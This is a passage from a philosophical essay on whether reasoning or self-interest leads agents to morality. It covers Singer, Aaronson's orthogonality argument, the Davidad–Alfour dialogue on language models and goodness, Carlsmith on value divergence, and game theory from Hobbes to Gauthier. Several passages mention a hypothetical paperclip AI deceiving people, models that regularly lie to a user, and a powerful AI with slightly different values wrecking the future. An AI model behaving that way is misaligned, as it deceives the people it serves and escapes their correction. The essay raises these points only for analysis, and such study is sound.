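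Smith illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, both excellent, called Shinger and Shcanlon after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds to reject them. One becomes a utilitarian, and the other concludes that morality is a kind of contract. Smith would like to say that at least one of them has reasoned from bad premises. But to say which, he would already need to know the moral facts, and the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that such facts exist. In 1994 he blamed such disagreements on group-think and intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he can't say what counts as either without assuming which view is correct.

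Smith still thinks that morality binds every reflective agent, but he now bases this on what agents are, which brings him close to Korsgaard. He points out that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite, for example, is better as a parasite the better it feeds off its host. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and then try to get it, so we can also rank them as agents by how well they do this. He argues that moral obligations follow from what the best agents would be like. The parasite is an awkward example because a better parasite is worse for its host. Smith has to show that agents are different in this respect, and Enoch's shmagent can still ask why he should care how he ranks as an agent.

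### Singer's widening circle

Peter Singer's argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) is partly about logic and partly about history. It requires rational beings to have begun defending their conduct to one another, but they don't all need to share any commitment at the outset.

1. People who live together have to justify what they do. "I took the food because I wanted it" won't satisfy those who went hungry.
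2. A justification that the others could accept must apply whoever is in each position. Anyone who offers one is treating his own interests as no more important than theirs merely because they are his.
3. People who have learned to argue like this within a group can ask why the group's interests should matter more than those of outsiders. "Because it's our group" is no better an answer than "because I wanted it".
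4. They can ask the same thing about nations, races and species. Singer thinks that the questions run out only when the circle of concern includes every creature that can suffer.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. People start reasoning for their own purposes, such as keeping food for themselves, and may reach conclusions they did not intend. This would explain how creatures that evolved to care about their relatives and neighbours could come to care about strangers.

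The main objection is that people can reason without coming to care about others. A man who tells his neighbours that food belongs to whoever needs it most may not believe it. Even a sincere egoist can be consistent if he is careful about what he claims. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian whom Singer greatly admires, conceded that we can't refute an egoist who says only that his happiness matters to him, and never that it is good from an impartial point of view.

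People who aren't egoists can also stop short of impartial concern. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a case in which you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special weight. I doubt that many people would spend the money as their more reflective selves advise, and it isn't obvious that those who bought the present would be reasoning badly. They might think that an argument against giving a partner a birthday present must contain a mistake.

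The pressure to justify oneself also depends on having someone to answer to, and the wearer of Gyges's ring has no one. Singer's best reply is that the habit of impartial reasoning, once acquired, still influences people when they are alone. This seems true of many people, though how many is an empirical question that his argument does not settle.

### Does learning improve people's goals?

Someone who rejects all three arguments can still think that learning usually makes people better, even if there are some well-read villains.

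In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He proposes instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which intelligence and goals can point in quite different directions but are still related. He accepts that some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it has normally taken some effort to separate intelligence from decent goals to that degree. He applies this to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. To deceive people well, the machine would have to understand moral philosophy better than they do, yet never use that understanding to question its own goal. Aaronson thinks such a machine is possible but hard to create.

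His evidence is mostly historical. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. In his account, it widened their empathy and helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also describes the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis. The Allies had John von Neumann, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, as well as philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. He says that Nazis with doctorates were mostly mediocrities who resented their more talented colleagues. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people.

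I think the war is weak evidence, partly because of how Aaronson selects his cases. He accepts the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions, but dismisses Martin Heidegger as the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. If we can reclassify awkward cases like this, very little could count against the claim. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are harder to dismiss, since both won the Nobel Prize in Physics before campaigning against "Jewish physics". The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had superb mathematicians and did much of the fighting.

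Other differences between the two sides could also explain the result. The Allies had more people, more factories and much more oil. Many of the scientists who helped them had left Europe because the Nazis or their allies were persecuting Jews, and a brilliant Jewish physicist with no morals would have had the same reason to leave. Their departure shows that a government which persecutes its scientists will lose them. That gives a tyrant a reason to spare scientists, but not to stop persecuting other people.

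The argument from education is better, but there are other possible explanations for moral change. Forethought points out that our values came out of the history we are judging, so it is no surprise that we see improvement in it. Much of the change also had causes other than better reasoning. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation and the Church gave up polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. Industrial economies may favour liberal values, and countries that trade with each other have an incentive to conform. Some of the change has also been for the worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now kill over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, although they are far better educated than their great-grandparents.

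Education may still have contributed. Britain put pressure on other countries only after a long campaign at home, in which abolitionists relied heavily on argument and testimony. But to find out how much reasoning contributed, we would have to compare people who are alike except in how much moral reasoning they have done. Studies of moral philosophers' conduct, discussed later, come closer to that comparison than the history of the last three centuries can.

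Even if education improves people's goals, it may not improve those of other minds. Most children who learn about slavery at school already like other people and dislike seeing them hurt, so the lesson can build on those feelings. The same lesson might teach Carl, who enjoyed tormenting the man under the shelf, new ways to hurt people. Aaronson knows that he is arguing from human cases, but replies that systems such as ChatGPT don't seem to pursue a single fixed goal, and that a machine with several loose goals, one of them the pursuit of wisdom, might not go on to turn people into paperclips. That is plausible, but it relies on wisdom being among the machine's goals from the start.

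### Is goodness a pattern that any capable mind would find?

Some people make the bolder claim that any sufficiently capable mind would work out what goodness is, whatever it started with. They sometimes call goodness a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently because it corresponds to a real pattern. The concept of a circle is presumably a natural abstraction, unlike the concept of a Tuesday.

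The AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), who directs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA, defended the claim in two online dialogues in 2026. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says he expects independent minds to discover and broadly agree on principles that value compassion, the relief of suffering and freedom from coercion. He doesn't expect them all to agree on giving each person one vote, or on the cosmic importance of burning incense. He accepts that people's values depend on the path they have taken, but he thinks the paths would converge if people reflected for long enough.

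He has changed his mind about this twice. Until about 2012 he thought that a mind better than humans at everything would also be better at morality. Then AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero mastered several games purely by playing against itself. He concluded that a system could become a superb strategist with no moral understanding at all. He now thinks this is possible in principle, but that the most efficient way to acquire broad strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and correct them. He believes that at some point between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models came to grasp what it means to be good.

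Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects to help people coordinate on slowing AI development, disagrees with Davidad in *Dialogue*. Alfour thinks that nobody, human or machine, has found a natural abstraction of goodness. If someone had, people could handle moral problems much as they handle integrals in calculus, with an agreed definition and standard methods that settle whole classes of cases. He says our moral ideas work tolerably well close to everyday experience but fail badly outside it. Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and suggests that the rights to life and property may be similar early results. Alfour thinks these rights have so many qualifications that they mainly show how little we understand them.

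Davidad and Alfour run into this problem in their dialogue when they discuss abortion. Davidad says it has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks of pregnancy and very great weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb, and Alfour immediately disputes both judgements. Physicists disagree about hard problems too, so this disagreement doesn't show that there is nothing to discover, but physicists can point to many easier problems that they have solved.

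They also disagree about what language models show. Davidad regained his confidence largely by talking to models, and he admits that this ought to make some people suspicious. Alfour answers that people's judgement adapts to whatever they spend their time with, so a thousand hours of conversation with a model is a poor way to assess it. He adds that the models regularly lie to him. Davidad agrees, but compares them to a student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in exams, though different ones from a student who doesn't understand it. The comparison is fair, but almost any behaviour is consistent with it unless we know in advance which mistakes would show a lack of understanding. Davidad does make one checkable prediction, that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032.

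I think a more serious difficulty is that all of these models learned from human writing. If they share an idea of goodness, they may have got it from the same books, just as the people in Smith's examples of moral agreement may have got theirs from the same upbringing. To test whether any capable mind would find the idea, we would need minds that hadn't learned it from us. AlphaZero is one, and it has no morality, but it knows only board games and so had little chance to find any. Davidad himself says it is crucial that today's systems took in human literature before they began to pursue goals, and that he wouldn't trust one with no grounding in human culture. His position is therefore more cautious than the slogan suggests. It gives some reason for hope about minds that start from human culture, but very little about others.

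One reader of the dialogue pointed out that a mind could fully understand goodness and not care about it. Davidad recognizes the difference, since he says that current models don't reliably act on the concept of goodness he thinks they have grasped. He expects that to improve as they reflect and train their successors.

### How small differences grow

Reflection might not improve matters even for minds that start out fairly decent. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they keep going for a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. On this view, people agree about morality as much as they do partly because they have reflected so little.

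Another reason is that much of what people agree on is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is getting what one wants will both favour curing malaria, because sick people have less pleasure and get less of what they want. As technology improves, the two could pursue their real aims more directly. The first might aim for a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would regard as nearly worthless.

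The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores a more extreme version of this worry in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He starts from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a very powerful AI whose values differed only slightly from ours would probably produce a future we would find worthless. Two goals can favor the same outcomes in all the familiar cases but different outcomes when someone searches far outside those cases for whatever scores highest on one goal. Carlsmith asks why this shouldn't also apply to other people.

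He borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, all the lines from Balboa Park follow the same route as far as West Oakland. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in opposite directions. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on many choices with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. Both would pay for a hospital, for example. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

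People may not notice such differences and reason their way past them because, on Yudkowsky's view as Carlsmith reports it, values lack a check that beliefs have. If I wrongly believe that a bridge will hold, I am likely to find out, but if I value the wrong thing, I may never run into anything that corrects me. I can remove the inconsistencies in my values, but there are many consistent sets of values, and the one I reach will depend on where I started and which arguments happened to impress me. Anyone who thinks that objective moral truths can correct my values would still need to explain how they do so, which Smith was unable to do.

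Forethought argues that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them or avoid learning them, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If there are none, there is no particular reason for different people's reflections to lead to the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has ever had.

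This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on every detail. The comparison with walking adds less to it than it seems to, because it assumes the ground is flat. Walkers on opposite sides of a valley may set off in different directions, but if they always go downhill, they will end up at the bottom together. Davidad thinks moral reflection is like this, while Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is at least partly a random walk. The comparison doesn't show which view is right.

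Carlsmith doesn't accept that tiny differences in values are always disastrous. If they were, nobody could trust anyone else with power, or even trust themselves after a moving book had slightly changed their values. He thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than a machine that filled it with paperclips. In a discussion of his essay, collected under *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader objects that if adding people with different values to the world were bad for the rest of us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and it probably isn't. Another replies that the argument is about what somebody might do with the power to remake everything, not about ordinary life, where people's concerns overlap a great deal and almost everyone wants to keep oxygen in the atmosphere.

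Divergence therefore matters more when the agents have more power. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian who came across the man with his leg under the shelf would both free him. But if they could rearrange the world at will, the classical utilitarian might replace him with something capable of more happiness, and the negative utilitarian might painlessly kill him so that he never suffered again.

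## The view that restraint pays a self-interested agent

Agents whose values never converge may still leave one another alone if they would lose more than they gain by hurting others. This defense of good conduct requires much weaker assumptions than Korsgaard's or Smith's, because the agent needs foresight but doesn't have to care about anyone else.

### The Foole and the sensible knave

Thomas Hobbes argued for this view in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where he replies to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them may be called unjust. But he says each man is responsible for his own survival and contentment, so breaking an agreement can't be against reason when he would gain by it. His main example is a betrayal that wins a kingdom, which would let the new king ignore both the reproaches and the power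 of other men.

Hobbes limits his answer to a man whose partner has already kept the agreement, or who lives under a government that could make him keep it. Where nobody can enforce a promise and neither side has yet done its part, he doesn't think the promise binds anyone. He says it would be unreasonable for this man to break the agreement even if he happened to come out ahead, since we should judge his choice by what he could foresee. Without a government, nobody can survive by his own strength or wits alone, so everyone needs allies. They won't knowingly take in a man who thinks it reasonable to betray those who help him. If they take him in by mistake, his safety depends on their never noticing, which he "cannot reasonably reckon upon". Hobbes adds that an attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and that a usurper who succeeds has shown other people how to do the same to him.

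This reply works best when the stakes are high. If losing one's allies is 10,000 times as bad as the betrayal is good, a one-in-5,000 chance of discovery makes the betrayal a bad bet. But the Foole needn't announce his principles, and other people's mistakes are sometimes easy to predict. The grocer who gave the departing traveller short weight had excellent reason to think the traveller would never find out, and he could have done little to her if he had.

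Hobbes uses self-preservation to defend restraint over a wide range of conduct. He thinks it gives us reason to be grateful, to pardon people who repent and offer security for the future, to punish only for the sake of some later good, and to avoid showing contempt. He compares a man who won't accommodate others to an awkwardly shaped stone that builders throw away. But he doesn't claim that prudence makes anyone nice. His case for gratitude is that people give only to benefit themselves and will stop giving if they come to regret it. He also says that a man who avoids wrongdoing out of fear may be guiltless in what he does without being a just man.

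A century later, in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that virtue almost always serves a person's interests, but allowed that justice may be an exception. A "sensible knave" might notice that a particular theft or broken promise would enrich him without doing much damage to society. The knave agrees that honesty is a good general policy, but thinks the wisest man follows it and "takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hobbes's reply to the Foole, that nobody would want him as an ally, works less well against the knave, who is a good ally nearly all the time.

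Hume admits that he will struggle to convince anyone who finds the knave's reasoning attractive. He says that most decent people hate treachery too much for any profit to make up for it. He adds that knaves who intend to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to meet a temptation they can't resist and lose their reputation for good. Even those who never get caught, he says, have given up a clear conscience for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

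A knave with no conscience has to worry only about overreaching. If he knows that he misjudges risks, or that he can't stop once he has started, he may do best to make honesty a fixed habit, but if he has a cool head, he can limit his cheating to safe occasions. This reason for restraint therefore gets weaker as people pursue their own interests more rationally. Hume's other answers appeal to people who already care what sort of person they are, so those answers presuppose some decency and can't produce it.

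### How much future cooperation needs

Hobbes and the Foole disagree partly about how much a person risks by losing his partners. Game theorists can quantify this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, the same two players play another with probability δ.

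Suppose Row's partner never forgives. She cooperates until Row defects, and then she defects in every remaining round. If Row always cooperates, he can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If he defects now, he gets 5 points. After that she will always defect, so he should too, and he gets 1 point in each later round. He can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

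δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If Row defects, he gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, there is one later round on average, so the gain and the loss are equal. When δ is 0.9, he can expect 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. When δ is 0.25, he can expect 4 from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting, so he should defect.

Cooperating with a more forgiving partner pays only if δ is higher. Suppose she plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Row's previous move. Row can defect, make up for it by cooperating while she defects, and then defect again, getting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is worth 5/(1 − δ²), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from steady cooperation if δ is below two thirds. If δ is between one half and two thirds, a selfish player would therefore cooperate with a partner who never forgives but exploit one who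 plays tit for tat.

The knave can use a similar calculation to decide when to cheat. Suppose δ is 0.9, so he can expect nine more rounds, and his partner can't always tell a defection from bad luck. Cheating once gains him 2 points. If his partner finds out and never forgives him, he loses 2 points in each later round, or 18 on average. He therefore benefits on average from cheating once if the chance of discovery is less than one in nine. If δ is 0.99, the chance must be less than one in 99. A longer expected future gives the knave fewer opportunities to gain by cheating, but it doesn't eliminate them.

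All this gives a selfish agent a good reason for restraint towards people who will meet him again and can tell what he did, but no reason to like them. Enemies would cooperate on the same terms, as long as the points already include any pleasure they take in each other's losses.

### Axelrod's tournaments

These calculations assume that each player knows how the other will respond. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to a tournament to find out what works against unfamiliar opponents. He received 14 entries and added a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. The winner was tit for tat, a very simple program submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, in which games ended at random. He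 received 62 entries from people who knew what had won before, and tit for tat won again.

Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. By this definition, a partner who punishes one defection forever is nice, and so is a selfish man who cooperates only because he fears retaliation. In the first tournament, the eight nice programs took the top eight places. In the second, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom 15.

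Joss, one of the losing programs in the first tournament, behaved much like Hume's knave. It played tit for tat, except that it defected about one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. When it met tit for tat, each of these defections set off a run of retaliation, and before long both programs were defecting almost constantly. Each scored fewer than half of the 600 points that two cooperators would have earned. Another program, Downing, tried to estimate how its partner responded to its moves and then choose whatever would earn it the most points. It came tenth. It started from the pessimistic assumption that partners would not respond to what it did, so it opened with two defections, which hurt its score for much of the tournament. Axelrod found that it would have won easily with a more optimistic assumption. Downing's strategy was calculating and selfish, but it lost because its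 initial assumption about other players was false.

A program's success also depended on which programs it played. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second, where some entrants had designed programs to exploit forgiveness. In a population that always defects, a lone player of tit for tat loses a little to everyone. Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs multiplied. The only program in the second tournament's top 15 that was not nice did well at first by exploiting weaker programs, then declined as those programs died out.

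Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it and its partners did well together. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that restraint, backed by prompt retaliation, can benefit a player among others who retaliate too. They are not evidence about niceness in the ordinary sense, since a completely selfish entrant who had read Axelrod's report would have had good reason to submit tit for tat.

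### When the players know which round is last

In theory, players can cooperate in this way only if they don't know which round will be the last. Suppose two players are rational, know this about each other, and know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can fear retaliation, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so neither gains anything by cooperating, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

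People rarely behave like this. They often cooperate until near the end, as Flood and Dresher's colleagues did for much of their hundred rounds. Experience brings them a little closer to the theory. When the economists Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games in the 1980s, the players first learned to cooperate, then defected earlier and earlier in later games.

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed why selfish players might cooperate anyway. Suppose Row thinks there is a small chance that Column always plays tit for tat. If Row defects early, he loses many rounds of mutual cooperation. Column is in fact selfish, but revealing this would be a mistake, so she imitates tit for tat until the last few rounds. Both do better because neither is sure what the other is like. If they were certain that they were both perfectly rational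 and selfish, they would defect from the start.

Greater rationality can undermine cooperation between self-interested players. A player who looks ahead sees that he can safely defect in the last round, and a partner who predicts this loses the reason to cooperate in earlier rounds. The problem disappears if the players care enough about each other to cooperate in the last round for its own sake. Niceness can therefore benefit an agent where restraint based on self-interest fails, provided that the agent's partners know about it.

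### Unfair arrangements can be stable too

When the game has no known end, the theory has the opposite problem and permits far too many outcomes. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Roughly, if the players are likely enough to meet again, any pattern of play can be a Nash equilibrium, as mutual defection is in the single game, as long as each player averages more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get 1 point per round by defecting, so the theorem covers every achievable pair of averages in which both get more than 1.

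Equal cooperation at 3 points each is one such arrangement. Another is for Column to cooperate in every round while Row alternates between cooperating and defecting. Row then averages 4 points and Column 1.5. Suppose that if either departs from this pattern, both defect for ever, and that δ is 0.9. Column is most tempted to rebel in one of two situations:

| Column's situation | If she goes along with it | If she defects |
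|---|---|---|
| Row is about to defect | 14.2 | 10 |
| Row is about to cooperate | 15.8 | 14 |

Column does better to go along with the arrangement in both cases. Row has no reason to deviate either, since he would give up a very good deal. Column might prefer equal cooperation, but she can't bring it about alone. Permanent mutual defection is also stable, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

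Anyone who holds that restraint pays has to accept that self-interest will keep people in an exploitative arrangement as well as a decent one, once they are in it. Column shows a great deal of restraint, but she benefits only in comparison with something worse. To predict which arrangement people will end up in, we need to know more than that they are rational, such as what they expect of each other and who was able to set the terms.

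An arrangement that is fair to the players may still be bad for outsiders. For example, two companies that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither undercuts the other, so their customers pay more.

### Extortion and generosity

Row's unfair arrangement needs both players to know the pattern and the punishment. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can impose an unfair arrangement without the other understanding it. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. One version of her strategy uses these probabilities:

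| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11 in 13 |
| She cooperated and he defected | 1 in 2 |
| She defected and he cooperated | 7 in 26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If her victim always defects, they soon get stuck in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds in the long run. He then averages about 1.91 points per round and she averages about 3.73. Whatever he does, her average exceeds 1 by three times as much as his does. He can therefore raise his score only by raising hers three times as much, and he does best by always cooperating.

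She can choose a ratio higher than three to one, but her best possible average never reaches 4.34 points. As it approaches that figure, his average falls towards 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate. With a ratio of one to one, one version of the strategy is tit for tat.

An extortioner's ideal victim responds sensibly to incentives. Press and Dyson contrast him with a player who realizes that the extortioner has a strategy and might change it. That player could refuse to cooperate, losing points for both of them, in the hope that she will settle for less. But this works only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped watching, he loses points and gains nothing. A proud man who would rather get 1 point than be cheated would be a poor victim, because the extortioner would get only 1 point too.

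The result attracted a lot of excitement, some of it misplaced. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), the mathematician Mike Shulman complained about the hype and thought people were misinterpreting the result. An extortioner gets more points than her partner, but not necessarily many. If two extortioners meet, each insists on a bigger share than the other, and they both get 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) makes a similar point about evolving populations, where extortion gives way to less coercive strategies. Extortioners could last longer if they recognized one another and treated each other more leniently, but their opponents would then evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

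Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 100 players to see what replaces extortion. In their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives her partner 3. Players tended to copy high scorers, and new strategies occasionally appeared. Populations that began with extortion moved towards what they call generous strategies. A generous player cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors only mildly. Either both players get the full reward for mutual cooperation, or the generous player ends up with less than her partner.

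A strategy can spread without ever beating anyone, because in a large population a player's success depends on her average score against everybody, and generous players do very well with each other. When the researchers allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

However, a generous strategy resists all rivals in a population of 100 only if a partner who undermines cooperation loses at least 51 points for every 100 that the generous player loses. A more lenient player can be exploited. The minimum is higher in smaller populations, and extortion does well in very small ones, because lowering one rival's score considerably improves a player's relative position when there are few players but hardly changes it when there are many.

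The players in these simulations don't reason about what to do. Stewart and Plotkin show which habits would spread if people copied success, which may help explain why humans are often generous without calculating. But a selfish player who does calculate still gains by extorting a partner who adapts to incentives. The finding therefore supports the idea that niceness could evolve more than the idea that it is rational. The same researchers later reported that selfish strategies can do better once the game itself becomes more flexible (*Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse*, 2014).

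### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

All the reasons for restraint so far depend on meeting the same partner again or on what others will learn. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a self-interested person can have good reason to cooperate even when neither applies, in a single prisoner's dilemma with a stranger.

Gauthier compares a straightforward maximizer, who always does whatever will bring him the most utility, with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with anyone she recognizes as another constrained maximizer and defects against everybody else. Hobbes had asked whether it is reasonable to keep an agreement. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, explains that Gauthier asks instead whether it is reasonable to be disposed to keep one. If people can see each other's dispositions, they will offer a constrained maximizer opportunities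 that they won't offer a straightforward one. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sums up the argument in two steps: it is rational to acquire the constrained maximizer's disposition because it brings the highest utility anyone can practically attain, and once we have it, it is rational to act on it.

If people were transparent, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. They could never safely cooperate if people were opaque. Gauthier thinks that we are translucent, meaning that others can judge our dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on how well others judge.

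To work out how good it must be, set the payoffs at 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. People meet at random, and three quantities matter:

- r is the share of the population who are constrained maximizers.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, so that he exploits her.

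In every other case both defect and get 1/3. A constrained maximizer gains an extra 1/3 when she meets her own kind and they recognize each other, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer takes her in. On average she gets

1/3 + rp × 1/3 − (1 − r)q × 1/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, so on average he gets

1/3 + rq × 2/3.

She does better than he does if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which we can rearrange as

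p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained (r = 1/2), successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation.

Suppose that p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, so p/q is 6. The constrained maximizer then averages about 0.42 and the straightforward maximizer about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, p/q falls to 2, and the constrained maximizer does worse, averaging about 0.38 against 0.43. The ratio needed for constraint to be the better strategy also depends on how common constraint is. It is a little over 2 when nine people in ten are constrained, and 11 when only one in ten is. Constrained maximizers can therefore be fairly poor judges of character and still do better if most people are constrained, but the first few in a mostly unconstrained population would have to be extremely good judges.

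Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, doubts that this shows constraint to be a rational choice. He argues that the calculation works for one person joining a population of people who simply follow rules, because she can treat r as fixed. But if everyone else is also deciding what kind of person to be, r depends on what they decide, and each person needs to know what the others will do before calculating.

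Gauthier's second step is also open to dispute. Once a constrained maximizer has convinced a stranger to cooperate, she would do better to defect, and in a single encounter she has nothing more to gain from her disposition. Parfit thought it could be rational to make yourself act irrationally. He imagined a robber who threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so the robber's threats no longer work. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally. Parfit would say the same of someone who made herself a constrained maximizer and then passed up an easy gain. Gauthier's argument could still give agents a reason to become trustworthy, without showing that each trustworthy act is rational.

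Even then, the trustworthy person might not be especially kind. *Morals by Convention* describes one of the hardest cases for Gauthier's theory, a rich man who won't let a starving woman take the crumbs from his table. Gauthier's principles forbid the man to gain by making her worse off, but they don't require him to feed her.

### Seeming trustworthy and being trustworthy

Gauthier's argument has a weakness that Glaucon would have spotted. People reward a constrained maximizer because they believe that she is one, so an agent would do even better by convincing them of this and then defecting. Take the population in which half are constrained, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1. A single straightforward maximizer who could pass for a constrained one would win the trust of 60 per cent of the constrained people he met, and would average about 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the people he was imitating. If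 every straightforward maximizer could do the same, q would rise to 0.6 and the constrained maximizers would average 1/3, the same as if nobody ever cooperated.

The economist Robert Frank gave the best-known reply in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions show whether someone can be trusted, because they are hard to fake. We can't easily blush on purpose or stop ourselves from blushing, and few people can deliberately move the muscles that draw the eyebrows together and upwards in grief. A person's face and voice tend to reveal whether she would feel terrible about cheating or is only pretending. It would therefore be difficult to get the advantages of seeming trustworthy without feeling what trustworthy people feel.

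Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They had strangers talk for up to half an hour, then play a single prisoner's dilemma in private and predict what their partners would do. About 74 per cent cooperated. Of the players whose partners expected them to cooperate, 81 per cent cooperated, while 57 per cent of those expected to defect did defect, roughly twice the defection rate for the whole group.

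So people can tell cooperators from defectors to some extent, but perhaps not well enough for Gauthier's argument. The players won $3, $2, $1 or nothing, in the same proportions as the payoffs above, so we can roughly work out p/q. The figures imply that people correctly identified about 89 per cent of the cooperators and mistook about 60 per cent of the defectors for cooperators. Two cooperators would then recognize each other about 80 per cent of the time, and p/q would be about 1.3. With 74 per cent of people cooperating, it would need to be above about 2.4 for cooperators to do better, so on this estimate the defectors still did better. People who have known each other for years, or who can ask around, presumably judge more accurately than strangers do after half an hour.

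Unlike the arguments from repeated games, Frank's account supports niceness as well as restraint. His honest person, whom Hume's knave could only imitate, refrains from cheating even when she is sure nobody will find out, because she would feel bad about it. But she can't acquire these feelings just by deciding that they would benefit her, as Hume had also noticed. He thought that anyone who could choose his own dispositions would choose benevolence, which is pleasant in itself and wins other people's goodwill, and that people fall short because they "do not feel themselves such". A selfish adult who finds Frank convincing might cultivate better habits or bring up his children to be kind, but he can't use the argument to become sincere right away.

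Spite can benefit a person, as can the emotions that make people trustworthy. In Frank's example, a thief is thinking of stealing a man's $200 briefcase. Going to court to get it back would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who thinks the owner is coolly rational can expect to get away with it. If the thief knows that the owner would be furious and would sue whatever it cost, the briefcase is safe. A reputation for spite can therefore protect a person. An evolutionary process that rewarded kindness because a reputation for it attracts partners could easily reward spite too.

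An agent who cares about others also doesn't have to care about everyone. If a merchant loves her regular partners and her face shows it, they will trust her enough to trade with her, whatever she feels about people she will never do business with.

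## The view that agents with different values would settle on shared norms

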